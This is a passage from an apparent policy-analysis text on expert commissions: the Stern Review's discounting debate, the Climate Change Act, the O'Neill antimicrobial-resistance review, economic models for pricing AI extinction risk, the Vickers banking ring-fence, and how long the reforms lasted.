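The third run is the most informative because it gives all generations almost equal weight, as Stern wanted, and the recommended policy is still modest early action. The high price in the second run came from combining a low δ with a low η. That combination also implies that people should save far more than they do. In Nordhaus's model, it nearly doubled the world's savings rate and cut current consumption by about 14 per cent, or $6 trillion a year.

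Nordhaus thought such a sacrifice was hard to justify morally. The review assumed that consumption per person would grow from about $7,600 in 2006 to $94,000 in 2200, or to about $81,000 if climate damage was severe. Stern was therefore asking poorer people to pay for the benefit of people more than ten times as rich. Nordhaus also argued that if the real aim was to prevent dangerous warming, governments should set a limit on warming directly instead of adjusting the discount rate until a model produced that limit.

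His argument assumes that our descendants will be rich, but averages hide the people who would suffer most. A farmer in Bangladesh in 2200 may not be ten times as rich as an American today. A high η both strengthens and weakens Stern's case, because someone who chooses it out of strong concern about inequality will worry more about poor countries hit by droughts but will be less willing to transfer money from today's poor to tomorrow's rich. Weitzman accused Stern of appealing to concern for poor countries in his prose while choosing a low η for his calculations.

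### Weitzman's argument from unlikely disasters

Weitzman thought Stern's rate too low but doubted that economists knew the right one. He argued that if two rates are equally likely to be correct, we should average the present values they produce, not the rates themselves. In the trillion-dollar example, the average of $249 billion and $4.7 billion is about $127 billion, which corresponds to a rate of about 2.1 per cent, well below the 3.45 per cent midpoint between 1.4 and 5.5 per cent. Over long periods, uncertainty about the right rate therefore brings the effective rate closer to the lower one.

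His more influential argument was about disasters. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expected further warming of about 2.8°C over the following century. From this estimate and its wide margin of error, Weitzman put the chance of more than 6°C at very roughly 3 per cent. No economic model is much use for such a planet, because temperatures have not been that high for tens of millions of years. He thought governments should see climate spending less as an investment for richer descendants and more as insurance against catastrophe.

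Extra money is worth far more to people in a ruined world than in a prosperous one. To price protection against ruin, economists multiply that extra value by the probability of each degree of ruin and add up the results. Known probabilities normally shrink fast enough, as outcomes get worse, to keep the total finite. But if economists have to estimate the probabilities from a limited record, the chance of extreme outcomes shrinks more slowly than the value of money in them rises, and the total has no limit. Weitzman concluded that anyone who ignored extreme outcomes had to explain why.

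Taken literally, the result would justify spending any amount on any danger with poorly known odds, so a government can't use it to divide a budget between climate change, pandemics and nuclear war. Weitzman himself asked how the worst outcomes of nuclear power, or of cooling the planet artificially, compared with those of climate change. Instead of Stern's immediate deep cuts, he preferred to increase cuts steadily over the next decade or two while scientists studied early warning signs and emergency measures. He left it to later generations to judge whether Stern had been right for the wrong reasons.

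### Stern's replies

Stern replied to Nordhaus that market interest rates can't determine how much one generation owes another, because they reflect decisions that individuals make for themselves over short or medium periods. In *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, a later defence of his position, Stern added that markets handle risk badly and that severe warming could make future people poorer. If g turned negative, the Ramsey formula would give a lower discount rate.

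He also denied that the discounted total was his main argument. In his lecture *The Economics of Climate Change* (Stern 2008), he compared models of climate damage to models of trade policy, which economists use to clarify an argument but would not use as its foundation. He preferred to ask what risks the world would run at different concentrations of greenhouse gases. If emissions grew unchecked, concentrations would reach about 750 parts per million or more by the end of the century. Stabilising at 750 parts per million would leave a 47 per cent chance of eventual warming above 5°C, compared with 7 per cent at 550. A reader can decide, without choosing a discount rate, whether that reduction in risk is worth 1 per cent of output.

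Weitzman suggested waiting for better information, but Dietz and Stern replied that greenhouse gases accumulate while scientists study them. Concentrations were rising by about 2.5 parts per million a year and, even at a constant rate, would pass 550 within about fifty years.

The comparison of risks is clearer and more honest than the cost comparison. But the government had launched the review with the 5 to 20 per cent figure, and Weitzman fairly complained that the team had given readers the impression that standard economics robustly supported its conclusions, when they depended on unusual assumptions. The review tested other assumptions in a postscript, but he called this half-hearted. Presenting the results at three discount rates at the front of the review would have taken one page.

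Economists' views have since moved towards Stern's. Skeptical Science, a website on climate research, describes a 2018 survey of more than 200 academics that found surprising agreement on a discount rate of about 2 per cent. At that rate, the trillion dollars of damage is worth a little over half what it is at Stern's rate and almost thirty times what it is at Nordhaus's.

### What caused the Climate Change Act

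The British parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, setting a legally binding target for cutting emissions by 2050. The Conservatives promised in 2025 to repeal the Act. People often credit it to Stern. The Centre for Public Impact's *Green legislation* presents the government's draft bill of March 2007 as a result of his recommendations. Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025) says only that the Act partly owes its existence to the review, and the order of events supports this more cautious claim.

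In early 2005, Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams of the environmental group Friends of the Earth drafted a climate bill. Three MPs from different parties introduced it that July, the month Brown announced the review. Friends of the Earth built a campaign, the Big Ask, around the bill, and 412 MPs eventually backed it, well over half the House of Commons.

David Cameron became Conservative leader in December 2005 and wanted to improve his party's image. On 1 September 2006 he supported the campaign and published a draft bill of his own. On 25 October he pressed Blair in parliament for a yes or no on legislation, but Blair would not commit. The Stern Review was published five days later, and in November the government promised a bill.

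The timing fits the view that Stern persuaded the government, but also the view that Cameron left it no choice. A former aide remembered David Miliband, the environment secretary, saying that Labour couldn't be the only major party against the bill. Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government says Miliband could win over Brown because of Cameron's enthusiasm. Brown had commissioned the review as Chancellor but was apparently still sceptical about binding targets. Business opinion had also begun to shift before Stern reported. John Cridland of the CBI recalled that the science had changed executives' minds in 2004 and early 2005.

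The contents of the Act are also evidence against Stern's influence. Worthington traces the Act's five-year limits on emissions to the campaigners' draft, although Cameron and many campaign groups were by then asking for yearly targets. Stern's central proposal was a price on carbon, through taxes, permits or regulation. *Climate change and the Stern Review*, published by the House of Commons Treasury Committee in February 2008, still recommended that the government put economic tools first.

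Parliament would probably have passed some climate law without the review. The review probably helped most by weakening the objection that Britain couldn't afford one, and in 2008 officials again put the cost at about 1 per cent of national output. That may have helped produce the near-unanimous vote for the bill, which only five Conservatives opposed. Stern's influence abroad may have been greater. At the UN climate conference in Bali in 2007, the officials who led the talks on long-term cooperation described the review as a turning point in understanding the economic case for action. This account comes from LSE, where Stern is a professor, so it is not a neutral source on his work.

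### The O'Neill review and 10 million deaths

As prime minister, Cameron ordered a similar review of drug-resistant infections in July 2014. He chose Jim O'Neill, a former chief economist of Goldman Sachs, to lead it, and the medical charity the Wellcome Trust shared the cost. O'Neill became a Treasury minister in 2015 while still leading the review, so it too was less independent than it looked.

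His team's first paper, in December 2014, forecast that drug-resistant infections would kill 10 million people a year by 2050, up from about 700,000, and cost the world economy $100 trillion in total. Politicians, journalists and scientists repeated the 10 million figure for years. It was easier to grasp than Stern's percentages and didn't depend on a discount rate.

The evidence behind the forecast was thin. In *PLOS Medicine* in 2016, Marlieke de Kraker, Andrew Stewardson and Stephan Harbarth showed that it extrapolated from limited data on bloodstream infections and from a scenario in which resistance rose sharply and the number of infections doubled. They argued that such a forecast could mislead governments about where to spend money.

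Later researchers had far more data. A large international study in *The Lancet* estimated that bacterial resistance directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. In 2024 the same research programme forecast that resistance would directly cause 1.91 million deaths a year by 2050, about a fifth of O'Neill's figure. It also forecast 8.22 million deaths a year in which a resistant infection played some part, whether or not the resistance itself caused the death. O'Neill's total included resistant malaria and HIV, so the forecasts are not strictly comparable. He was right to warn of rising deaths, but his figure was probably several times too high for the deaths that better drugs could prevent.

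Governments acted on the cheaper proposals. The UN General Assembly held a high-level meeting on antimicrobial resistance in September 2016, and British farms more than halved their use of antibiotics after 2014. O'Neill also wanted countries to pay companies about $1 billion for each useful new antibiotic, because doctors hold new antibiotics in reserve, so companies sell few of them. The leading economies did not create that system, but Britain adopted a smaller version and now pays companies a fixed yearly fee for some antibiotics, however little the health service uses them.

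### Pricing AI catastrophe

The best-known attempt to price catastrophic AI risk is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). Jones starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output to limit a disease that killed about 0.3 per cent of the people it threatened. He argues that many experts consider the risk from advanced AI at least as large.

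American officials value a life at about $10 million, which economists infer from how much people pay to reduce small risks. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's yearly output per person of about $85,000. Jones leaves future generations out of his main calculation, so it does not depend on Stern's ethical assumptions.

He assumes a single danger of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years, which people can reduce by spending during that period. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. On his assumptions, the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies this equation:

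e^(ks) = k × m × p × V × (1 − s)²

Here p is the chance of extinction if nobody spends anything, m is the share of that risk that spending could remove, k measures how quickly spending removes it, and V is the value of a remaining life in years of consumption. His baseline values are 1 per cent for p, 50 per cent for m, about 6.9 for k and 122 for V. With these values, the best level of spending is 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years. The next table shows the best level when one input changes and the others stay at their baseline.

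| Input | Baseline | With a lower value | With a higher value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction without spending | 1% | 8.3% of output (at 0.5%) | 23.2% (at 2%) |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 5.9% (at 20%) | 20.8% (at 80%) |
| Share of the removable risk that a whole year's output would remove | 50% | 7.2% (at 20%) | 12.5% (at 80%) |
| Value of a life | $10 million | 8.3% (at $5 million) | 20.2% (at $15 million) |
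| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 16.9% (at 5 years) | 10.2% (at 20 years) |

The discount rate has surprisingly little effect on Jones's result. Jones discounts the future by 1 per cent a year. Using Stern's 1.4 per cent instead gives spending of about 15 per cent of output, and Nordhaus's 5.5 per cent gives about 11 per cent. Moving from Stern's rate to Nordhaus's changed the value of climate damage fiftyfold, but it changes spending here by less than a third because the danger is ten years away instead of a hundred.

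The probability of catastrophe matters far more. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. In his equation, a 5 per cent risk justifies spending about a third of national output, but at 0.1 per cent the best amount to spend is zero.

The model's weakest inputs are the two that describe what spending can achieve. Nobody has measured how much an extra billion dollars of safety research reduces the chance of disaster, and Jones doesn't claim to know. He ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output, but it was zero in 33.1 per cent of runs, mostly those where the risk was small and money could do little to reduce it. A minister who quoted only the average would repeat the mistake Stern's team made with its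 headline. The random draws also treat every value in a range as equally likely, which reflects ignorance about the inputs rather than evidence.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that such models assume an AI with the wrong goals would harm people, and leave out what it would gain by harming or helping them. That argument could lower the probability of harm, but the calculation would still be useful. The same paper summarises Jones's earlier work on whether to accept the risk at all. He found that explosive growth could justify the danger only if AI greatly lengthened lives or if people valued extra wealth almost as much as Stern's η of 1 implies. With a higher η, people who are already comfortable gain too little from more money to risk their lives for it. Stern's low η therefore supports taking risks with AI, even though it supported caution on climate.

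Estimates of the total cost of human extinction are much less useful. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) puts it at between $487 trillion and $600 trillion. The lower figure is the world's total wealth, which would be worth nothing if nobody were left to own it. The higher figure assumes a value of $50,000 per life, one two-hundredth of the value American officials use.

Financial markets can't supply the missing probability either. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models how investors would price shares if AI might suddenly make the economy much richer while displacing many households. In the model, with a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of that event and no risk of extinction, AI shares trade at about 15.5 times their dividends and other shares at about 11. A higher risk of extinction narrows the gap, because investors value a payout less if they may not live to collect it. A small gap could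 therefore mean that investors expect little from AI, or that they expect large gains but also see a risk of extinction.

Jones's equation is more useful for finding how high the risk must be before spending is worthwhile. With his baseline values, some spending is justified if the chance of extinction over the decade exceeds about 0.24 per cent. If spending a whole year's output would remove only a fifth of the removable risk instead of half, the threshold rises to about 0.7 per cent. Ministers who can't agree whether the risk is 1 or 10 per cent may still agree that it is higher than 0.7 per cent.

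## Designing a remedy that a powerful industry will resist: the UK Independent Commission on Banking

The Independent Commission on Banking, known as the Vickers Commission after its chair, faced opposition from some of the richest companies in Britain, whereas the Stern Review's opponents were mostly other economists. The banks would have to pay for the commission's proposals and had the money and contacts to fight them. In September 2011 it recommended that large banks put ordinary banking behind a legal barrier, called the ring-fence, and have much more capital to absorb losses. Parliament made the ring-fence law in 2013, and it took full effect on 1 January 2019.

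### Ordinary deposits, trading risks and an unwritten promise

Before 2008 a British bank could hold customers' wages, lend to shops and homebuyers, and trade derivatives on world markets, all within one company. (Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a currency or an interest rate.) If the traders lost heavily, the loss fell on the same small pool of shareholders' money that protected the rest of the bank. If that ran out, the whole bank would fail, and people could lose access to the accounts they used to buy food and pay staff.

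Investors knew governments would not allow that, so they lent to big banks at low interest rates, expecting the state to step in if a bank could not repay them. Economists call this unwritten promise the implicit guarantee. The Independent Commission on Banking's *Final Report* (2011) cited estimates of its value to British banks ranging from £6 billion to £40 billion a year, and said the true figure was probably above £10 billion.

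The danger had built up over about a decade. British banks had traditionally owned assets worth about twenty times their equity, the money that belongs to shareholders. By the eve of the crisis the figure was about forty times, so a 2.5 per cent fall in asset values would have wiped out the shareholders. Few people in authority were alarmed. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *First Report* (2012) quotes the Bank of England's view in July 2006 that "far and away the most likely outcome" was that none of the weaknesses it had listed would cause trouble.

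In 2008 and 2009 the government put £45 billion into Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and £20 billion into Lloyds TSB and HBOS, which merged in early 2009. The recession cost far more. Four years after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, British output was still more than 13 per cent below its earlier trend.

### A commission with about a year to report

The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats formed a coalition in May 2010 without having settled whether to break up the banks, which Vince Cable, the Liberal Democrat business secretary, had argued for in opposition. In its programme, the coalition gave the question to a commission. The Treasury set a deadline of September 2011, according to its announcement on Wired-GOV, and the commission was to report to a cabinet committee under George Osborne, the Conservative Chancellor, with Cable as his deputy. Like the Pensions Commission,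 the banking commission let senior ministers postpone an argument, but for fifteen months instead of nearly three years.

The remit covered the structure of banks, competition between them, and ways to make failures rarer and less harmful. The members also had to consider lending, the economic recovery, the public finances and the competitiveness of British finance, which gave the banks several grounds for objecting. The government had its own interest because it now held large stakes in RBS and Lloyds. Osborne told MPs he would wait for the findings before deciding how to sell the stakes, according to City A.M.'s *Ex-OFT expert brought in to probe banks*.

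John Vickers was an Oxford economist who had been chief economist of the Bank of England and head of the Office of Fair Trading. The other members were Clare Spottiswoode, a former gas regulator; Martin Taylor, a former chief executive of Barclays; Bill Winters, who had helped run JPMorgan's investment bank; and Martin Wolf of the *Financial Times*. None of them held elected office, and Taylor and Winters knew from working at large banks how one might try to get round a rule.

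The commission published a list of options in September 2010, then held hearings with the banks and public meetings around the country. Its interim report, in April 2011, backed a ring-fence instead of a full split. The Pensions Commission had used its first report to win agreement on the facts, but Vickers and his colleagues used their interim report to test a remedy, and more than 170 submissions showed them where opposition would come from. Bank shares rose on the day, which shows only that investors had feared something worse, but Tax Research UK's *All you need to know about the Banking Commission report* (2011) took the rise as a sign that the banks had got away with it again.

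### What goes on each side of the ring-fence

The commissioners asked which services would cause serious harm if they stopped even briefly. They chose deposits and overdrafts for individuals and small and medium-sized businesses, because these customers need them for daily payments and can't quickly find an alternative. They left out mortgages because a family whose mortgage lender fails can usually borrow elsewhere, and because reserving loans for ring-fenced banks would have shut out other lenders.

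| Only inside the ring-fence | On either side | Only outside |
|---|---|---|
| Deposits and overdrafts for individuals and small and medium-sized businesses | Mortgages and other household loans; deposits from, and simple loans to, large companies outside finance | Trading in securities and derivatives; most services to other financial companies; services to customers outside the European Economic Area |

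A ring-fenced bank could still use derivatives to reduce its own risks. The commissioners expected between one-sixth and one-third of British banks' £6 trillion of assets to be inside the ring-fence.

One group could own businesses on both sides, but the rules governed how they dealt with each other:

- The ring-fenced bank is a separate company, with enough capital and cash of its own to stand alone.
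- Most of its directors, including the chair, are independent, and it publishes accounts as if its shares traded separately.
- It treats the rest of the group as it would an outside company, so it can't lend the group's investment bank more than regulators would let it lend to a stranger.
- It may pay dividends to the group only while its own capital stays above the required level. The group may put money in to rescue it at any time.
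- If the rest of the group fails, the authorities can detach the ring-fenced bank within days and keep its staff, computers and payments running.

The commissioners wrote principles instead of a list of banned products. They had in mind the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated deposit-taking from most securities business in the United States until new products such as derivatives weakened it. They left the detailed rules to others, which gave the banks a chance to lobby over them. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission later avoided this by drafting legislation itself, but it did not face a rich industry opposing every clause.

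### Enough money to absorb losses

A ring-fence does not protect a bank from its own bad loans. Opponents pointed to Northern Rock, a mortgage lender with no investment bank attached, whose customers queued to withdraw their savings in 2007, and to Lehman Brothers, which was not a high-street bank. The commissioners replied that the other half of their plan dealt with such cases.

That half concerned capital. Regulators measure a bank's capital against its risk-weighted assets, which count safer assets at less than their full value and typically total about half of what the bank owns. The international Basel III rules required equity of at least 7 per cent of this total by 2019. The commission wanted 10 per cent for large ring-fenced banks. It also wanted equity, other capital and long-term bonds that regulators could write down in a crisis to total at least 17 per cent, and up to 20 per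 cent for a bank that would be hard to wind up.

Take an invented ring-fenced bank with £200 billion of assets, or £100 billion after risk weighting. This table shows who would bear its losses, in order:

| Who loses | Share of risk-weighted assets | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 10% | £10 billion |
| Holders of other capital | 3.5% | £3.5 billion |
| Holders of long-term bonds that regulators can write down | 3.5% | £3.5 billion |
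| Other unsecured creditors | No minimum | Whatever the bank owes them |
| Insured depositors, or the insurance scheme that repays them | Last in line | – |

A loss of £9 billion would leave £8 billion, enough to meet the basic international minimum for total capital. At the end of 2007, RBS had equity of only 1.2 per cent of its assets. At that ratio, the invented bank would have had £2.4 billion in equity.

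Before the crisis, risk weights had fallen while the real risk was rising. The commission therefore proposed a minimum capital requirement that did not depend on risk weights. A large ring-fenced bank would need equity and similar capital of at least 4.06 per cent of all its assets. In the example, that is £8.1 billion, compared with £6 billion under the international minimum of 3 per cent.

The commissioners would have liked banks to hold more equity than they recommended. They wrote that the desirable level was 10 per cent "at the very least", and the highest estimates they used put the ideal at 20 per cent. They held back mainly because business might move to foreign banks or to lightly regulated lenders.

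### The commission's estimates of costs and benefits

The commissioners estimated that their proposals would cost the banks £4 billion to £7 billion a year before tax, but would cost the economy only £1 billion to £3 billion a year. At least half of the banks' cost would come from losing the implicit government guarantee. When investors no longer expect a rescue, they charge banks more to borrow, but taxpayers carry less risk, so this part of the cost does not make the country as a whole poorer.

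To estimate the benefits, the commission used an international survey in which the median banking crisis cost 63 per cent of a year's national output and a crisis came every twenty to twenty-five years. That averages almost 3 per cent of output a year, or about £40 billion for Britain. The commission calculated that its plan would pay for itself if it reduced the likelihood or cost of crises by between 2.5 and 7.5 per cent, though it didn't claim to know how many crises the plan would prevent.

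That threshold depends on what a crisis costs, and the estimates in the survey ranged from 19 to 163 per cent of output. At 19 per cent, crises would cost Britain about £12.5 billion a year, and a plan costing £3 billion would have to prevent about a quarter of that loss to break even. The plan might still meet this higher threshold. The commissioners said that such sums were not the main basis for their recommendations. Stern's team could usefully have put the same warning beside its own headline figure.

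### Why the commission did not split the banks

Paul Volcker, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, told the parliamentary commission in 2012 that ring-fences "tend to be permeable over time". He also thought a banking group would protect anything that carried its name, whatever the rules said. Tax Research UK expected the banks to get round the fence by lending within the group, often offshore. The limit on such lending was meant to prevent that, but it would work only if supervisors could see the loans.

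The commissioners gave three reasons for stopping short of a full split. A bank that only takes deposits and lends at home can fail when house prices fall, and a wider group might then rescue it. With full separation, banks might also lose the benefit of spreading their risks, which analysts put at up to £4 billion a year. And European law made it doubtful that Britain could stop an investment bank from another member state buying a British high-street bank.

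One objection to the rescue argument is that a shared name might start a run on the ring-fenced bank when the group's investment bank fails. The commissioners accepted this, but said the authorities could then take over a bank that was still solvent. The cost argument was weaker, since the academic evidence was mixed and the banks had supplied few figures. The economist John Kay said that if the ring-fence worked, Barclays should want to split itself up. The legal argument was probably the most practical for a commission that wanted a law soon.

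The banks objected from the other side. RBS wanted to let existing reforms "bed down" before adding the burden of ring-fencing, and Barclays saw marginal benefits at best. Taylor recalled that when the banks realised where the commission was heading, they all asked for the Volcker rule instead. This American rule stops banks from trading with their own money but lets them keep most of their other investment banking, so it would have inconvenienced them much less. Criticism from both sides probably made the ring-fence look moderate to ministers, though it does not prove that the commission was right.

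### Lobbying between the report and the law

Osborne welcomed the ring-fence in principle on the day of the final report, in his *Statement by the Chancellor of the Exchequer*. The government published its full response that December and a draft bill in October 2012. By then it had departed from the commission's plan in five ways. It exempted smaller banks, let ring-fenced banks sell simple derivatives to customers and allowed them to own some assets outside Europe. It was prepared to excuse large banks' overseas operations from holding some of the extra loss-absorbing money, and it kept the international minimum leverage ratio of 3 per cent instead of adopting the commission's 4.06 per cent.

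The evidence does not show which of these changes the banks obtained by lobbying. Some had respectable reasons, since a small bank's failure threatens nobody else and a small firm may want to fix the interest rate on its loan. But Andrew Bailey, then a senior regulator, spoke of "a very powerful lobby", and Mervyn King, the governor of the Bank of England, said that when regulation became a negotiation with the banks, there was only one winner. Kay had called the commission's report 98 per cent of a loaf, but a year later he was worried about lobbyists weakening it in small ways.

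The government kept the ring-fence but changed less visible provisions. Most voters could understand why their savings should be kept apart from trading, but hardly anyone outside banking would have noticed that the leverage floor was 1.06 percentage points lower than the commission had proposed. A commission facing a strong industry therefore benefits from one memorable proposal, but it also needs someone to defend the technical provisions behind it.

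In the summer of 2012, regulators revealed that Barclays had tried to manipulate LIBOR, an interest rate used in contracts around the world. Parliament responded to this new scandal by setting up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, ten MPs and peers under the Conservative MP Andrew Tyrie. The government also asked the commission to examine the draft bill, and it had fewer than ten sitting weeks to do so.

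Volcker told the commission's members how Glass-Steagall had weakened over time. The law allowed a bank's subsidiary to deal in securities if it was not "principally engaged" in the business. For thirty years people took that to mean no dealing at all. Then regulators let dealing make up 5 per cent of a subsidiary's activity, and later about 25 per cent, so the separation had largely gone by the time Congress repealed it in 1999. Adair Turner, who had chaired the Pensions Commission and now led the financial regulator, worried about what would happen once everyone who remembered 2008 had retired.

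In December 2012, the parliamentary commission responded by proposing to "electrify" the ring-fence. It recommended that the regulator be able to force a banking group to split completely if the group's conduct put the purpose of the fence at risk, subject to a Treasury veto. It also recommended regular independent reviews of whether the whole industry needed splitting. Without the threat of a split, a bank that bent the rules risked little more than an order to stop. UK Parliament's *Ring-fence needs electrification, says Banking Commission report* (2012) quotes Tyrie's view that history shows banks will game the rules unless they have a reason not to.

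The two sides also disagreed about how much detail belonged in the Act. Osborne warned that fixed rules would be a Maginot line, the French border defences that the German army went round in 1940, because banks would have bypassed them by 2022. Tyrie's commission replied that leaving the details to ministers would give lobbyists a permanent target. Both were right. The Act left much of the detail to later orders and regulators' rules, which made the fence easier to adapt to new products but also easier to weaken.

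The government accepted the threat to break up an individual banking group. Korotana (2015) confirms in *The Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* that the final Act combined Vickers's ring-fence with this threat, which applied from the beginning. For the industry as a whole, the Act required only an independent review after the ring-fence had started. Ministers came round to part of the parliamentary commission's case within a few months.

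### Seven years to comply

The Act became law in December 2013, twenty-seven months after Vickers reported, so it would have fallen just outside the two-year limit in Tama's counts of adopted recommendations. The banks then had five more years. The final report had set 2019 as the latest date, to match Basel III, which was later than people had expected, according to Shackle (2011), in *What does the Vickers report mean for British banks?*

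The commissioners chose a late deadline because banks that had to find capital quickly might cut lending during a weak recovery. The late deadline also answered the banks' most persuasive objection and let them spread the cost of reorganising. But it left the old structure in place for most of a decade and gave the banks longer to argue for exceptions. If a crisis had come in 2016, the ring-fence would have been half built. Passing the Act early reduced the danger of delay, because the banks knew what they had to build and a later government would have had to repeal the law to stop the reform.

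When the rules took full effect, they covered banks with more than £25 billion of retail deposits. HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026), which proposes loosening the rules, lists five groups with ring-fenced banks: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest (formerly RBS) and Santander.

### Why the European plan failed

The European Commission appointed a similar group under Erkki Liikanen, the governor of Finland's central bank. The group reported in October 2012 and proposed fencing off trading instead of deposits. A bank with a large trading business would have to move it into a separate company in the same group. This included trading with the bank's own money and market making, which means standing ready to buy and sell securities for others. The deposit-taking bank could still help companies issue shares and bonds, which Vickers would have put outside the fence.

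The European Commission turned the idea into a draft law in January 2014. The draft would have banned the largest banks from trading with their own money and let supervisors decide whether to separate other activities. The European Parliament could not agree on a position in 2015, and in 2017 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the plan, arguing that other reforms had dealt with the main risks. France and Germany, which had big banks of the kind Liikanen wanted to divide, had already passed milder laws.

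Both expert groups drew on the same crisis and recommended a form of ring-fence, so the quality of the idea is unlikely to explain the difference in outcome. Vickers needed the support of one government, which had a majority and had promised his commission in its programme. The opposition also broadly supported him. Liikanen's proposal needed the agreement of national governments and a divided European Parliament, and it reached them more than five years after Lehman's collapse, when Britain's Act was already law. The LIBOR scandal had also revived British anger at the banks just as MPs were about to examine the bill. Governments can't plan for a scandal like that, but they can have a draft law ready while the public still remembers the crisis.

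## Making the change last: what became of the reforms

No British parliament can bind the next one, and Dutch and Australian governments can also undo most of what their predecessors did, so reformers can only make a change difficult to reverse. The difficulty depends largely on what happens if a future minister does nothing, and on who would notice a loss if the minister abolished the reform.

### Automatic enrolment and the state pension

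Parliament put the first Pensions Commission's savings plan into law in 2008, under Labour. The coalition that took office in 2010 ordered a review, kept the plan and started it in October 2012 with the largest employers. Smaller firms followed over several years. The minimum contribution began at 2 per cent of a band of earnings, rose to 5 per cent in April 2018 and reached the full 8 per cent a year later.

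Workers save unless they opt out, and the system keeps running unless ministers change it. About every three years, employers must re-enrol most workers who have left. The UK government's press release *Britain is undersaving for retirement warns Pensions Commission* (2026) reports that 89 per cent of eligible employees now save, up from 55 per cent in 2012. The second Pensions Commission's interim report, *Pensions 2050* (May 2026), puts the opt-out rate at only 8 to 10 per cent and reports that about 11 million more people are saving than in 2012. Nest, the low-cost national scheme, has 13.8 million members and over £50 billion. Abolishing the system would end employers' payments into accounts that millions of people can look up, and no government has proposed it.

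The contribution rate has been harder to change than the first commission expected. The 8 per cent rate applies only to earnings between £6,240 and £50,270, so someone on £30,000 saves £1,901 a year, or 6.3 per cent of pay, and someone on £12,000 saves £461, or 3.8 per cent. The first commission meant the 8 per cent rate to be a floor, with voluntary saving on top, but it has become "more of a norm than a minimum". A third of eligible private-sector employees get only the legal minimum.

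The second commission, which includes Jeannie Drake from the first, estimates that 15 million people, 43 per cent of those of working age, are saving too little. According to the government's press release, the number could reach 19 million without action. The 15 million estimate uses the first commission's targets for retirement income, which the new commissioners suspect are too ambitious and identify the wrong people as saving too little. By a different test, whether people will be able to afford a basic minimum standard of living, 13 per cent fall short. The commission will make its recommendations in 2027, but the government has already ruled out higher contributions during this parliament.

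The first commission had also asked for an independent body to review the whole settlement regularly, but no government created one. The law now requires a review of the state pension age at least every six years, and ministers review the earnings thresholds for automatic enrolment every year, but nobody outside government had a duty to ask whether the minimum contribution of 8 per cent was enough.

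The state pension reforms also survived, though not as the commissioners designed them. They wanted the pension to rise with earnings, but since 2011 governments have used a more generous rule, the triple lock, which raises it by the highest of earnings growth, inflation and 2.5 per cent. The full pension is now worth 30 per cent of median earnings, close to the 31 per cent the commissioners intended. Governments have also brought forward the rise in the pension age, which will reach 67 by 2028, twelve years earlier than the commissioners advised.

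In September 2026, Paul Jones (2026) reported in *Burnham to scrap pension triple lock after next election* that Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, planned to change the triple lock after the next election to help pay for social care. The former pensions minister Paul Maynard (2026), in *Why pensions adequacy risks becoming nobody's problem*, thinks annual politics will still drive the new version. Chris Curry (2026), in *PPI*, a column from the Pensions Policy Institute, expects the change to give private pensions a bigger role. That would make the 8 per cent minimum contribution more important. The second commission projects that 54 per cent of people retiring in the 2050s will have saved too little if the state pension grows more slowly than its central forecast assumes.

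### The Delta Act

The Dutch parliament passed the Delta Act in 2011, and it took effect in January 2012. By then a centre-right cabinet had replaced the coalition that appointed the Delta Committee. The act created the Delta Programme, a rolling plan for flood protection and fresh water, which the minister must present to parliament every September with the budget. A Delta Commissioner, a senior official with a legal mandate, prepares the plan and pushes ministries, provinces, towns and water boards to carry it out. The Delta Fund pays for the programme. It can carry unspent money into later years, and its budget sets out spending more than a decade ahead.

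If a minister does nothing, the commissioner still produces a plan and the fund still pays for it. A minister can take money from the fund, but has to show the cut in a budget that parliament reads alongside the list of dike projects the cut would delay. The water boards, elected regional authorities that maintain the dikes, also have a reason to object, because they pay about half the cost of strengthening the main defences through their own taxes and rely on the state for the other half.

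The committee got less money and certainty than it had asked for. It wanted to finance the fund with loans and natural gas income, outside the yearly budget, but the cabinet refused. The fund started in 2013 with about 1 billion euros a year, most of which the government was already spending on water. The committee had asked for 1.2 to 1.6 billion a year on top of existing spending.

The main recommendation, to make every area ten times safer, lasted in a changed form. The government worked out a standard for each stretch of dike so that by 2050 nobody behind the main defences should face a yearly chance of more than 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood. Those standards became law in January 2017 and require the water boards and the state to strengthen at least 1,500 kilometres of dikes. The work has been slower and more expensive than planned. The cabinet dropped the plan to raise the IJsselmeer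 by up to 1.5 metres. No large party has campaigned to repeal the act.

### The Climate Change Act

Britain's Climate Change Act sets an emissions target for 2050 and requires the government to set interim limits. Every five years, ministers must put to parliament a carbon budget, a legal limit on emissions over a five-year period. They must set each budget twelve years before its period begins, then prepare policies capable of meeting it. The Climate Change Committee, an independent body of experts, advises on each budget and reports every year on progress. The government must respond to those reports but can reject the advice.

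Because of the twelve-year gap, ministers never set a limit they expect to meet themselves, which makes an ambitious budget easier to agree and easier to neglect later. The duty to have a workable plan guards against this neglect. As Carbon Brief recounts, the High Court ruled the plan for the 2033–2037 budget unlawful in July 2022 because it lacked detail, then ruled its replacement unlawful in May 2024. A minister who does nothing about carbon budgets therefore breaks the law, and people outside government can take the matter to court, as campaign groups did in both cases.

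The act became stricter over its first decade. The draft bill set a 2050 target of cutting emissions by 60 per cent from 1990 levels. The target rose to 80 per cent before the bill passed, and in 2019 Theresa May's Conservative government raised it to net zero, meaning that Britain would remove as much greenhouse gas as it emits. Britain met the first three carbon budgets, helped by a recession and the decline of coal. Carbon Brief counts 69 countries that have passed similar laws, up from four in 2008.

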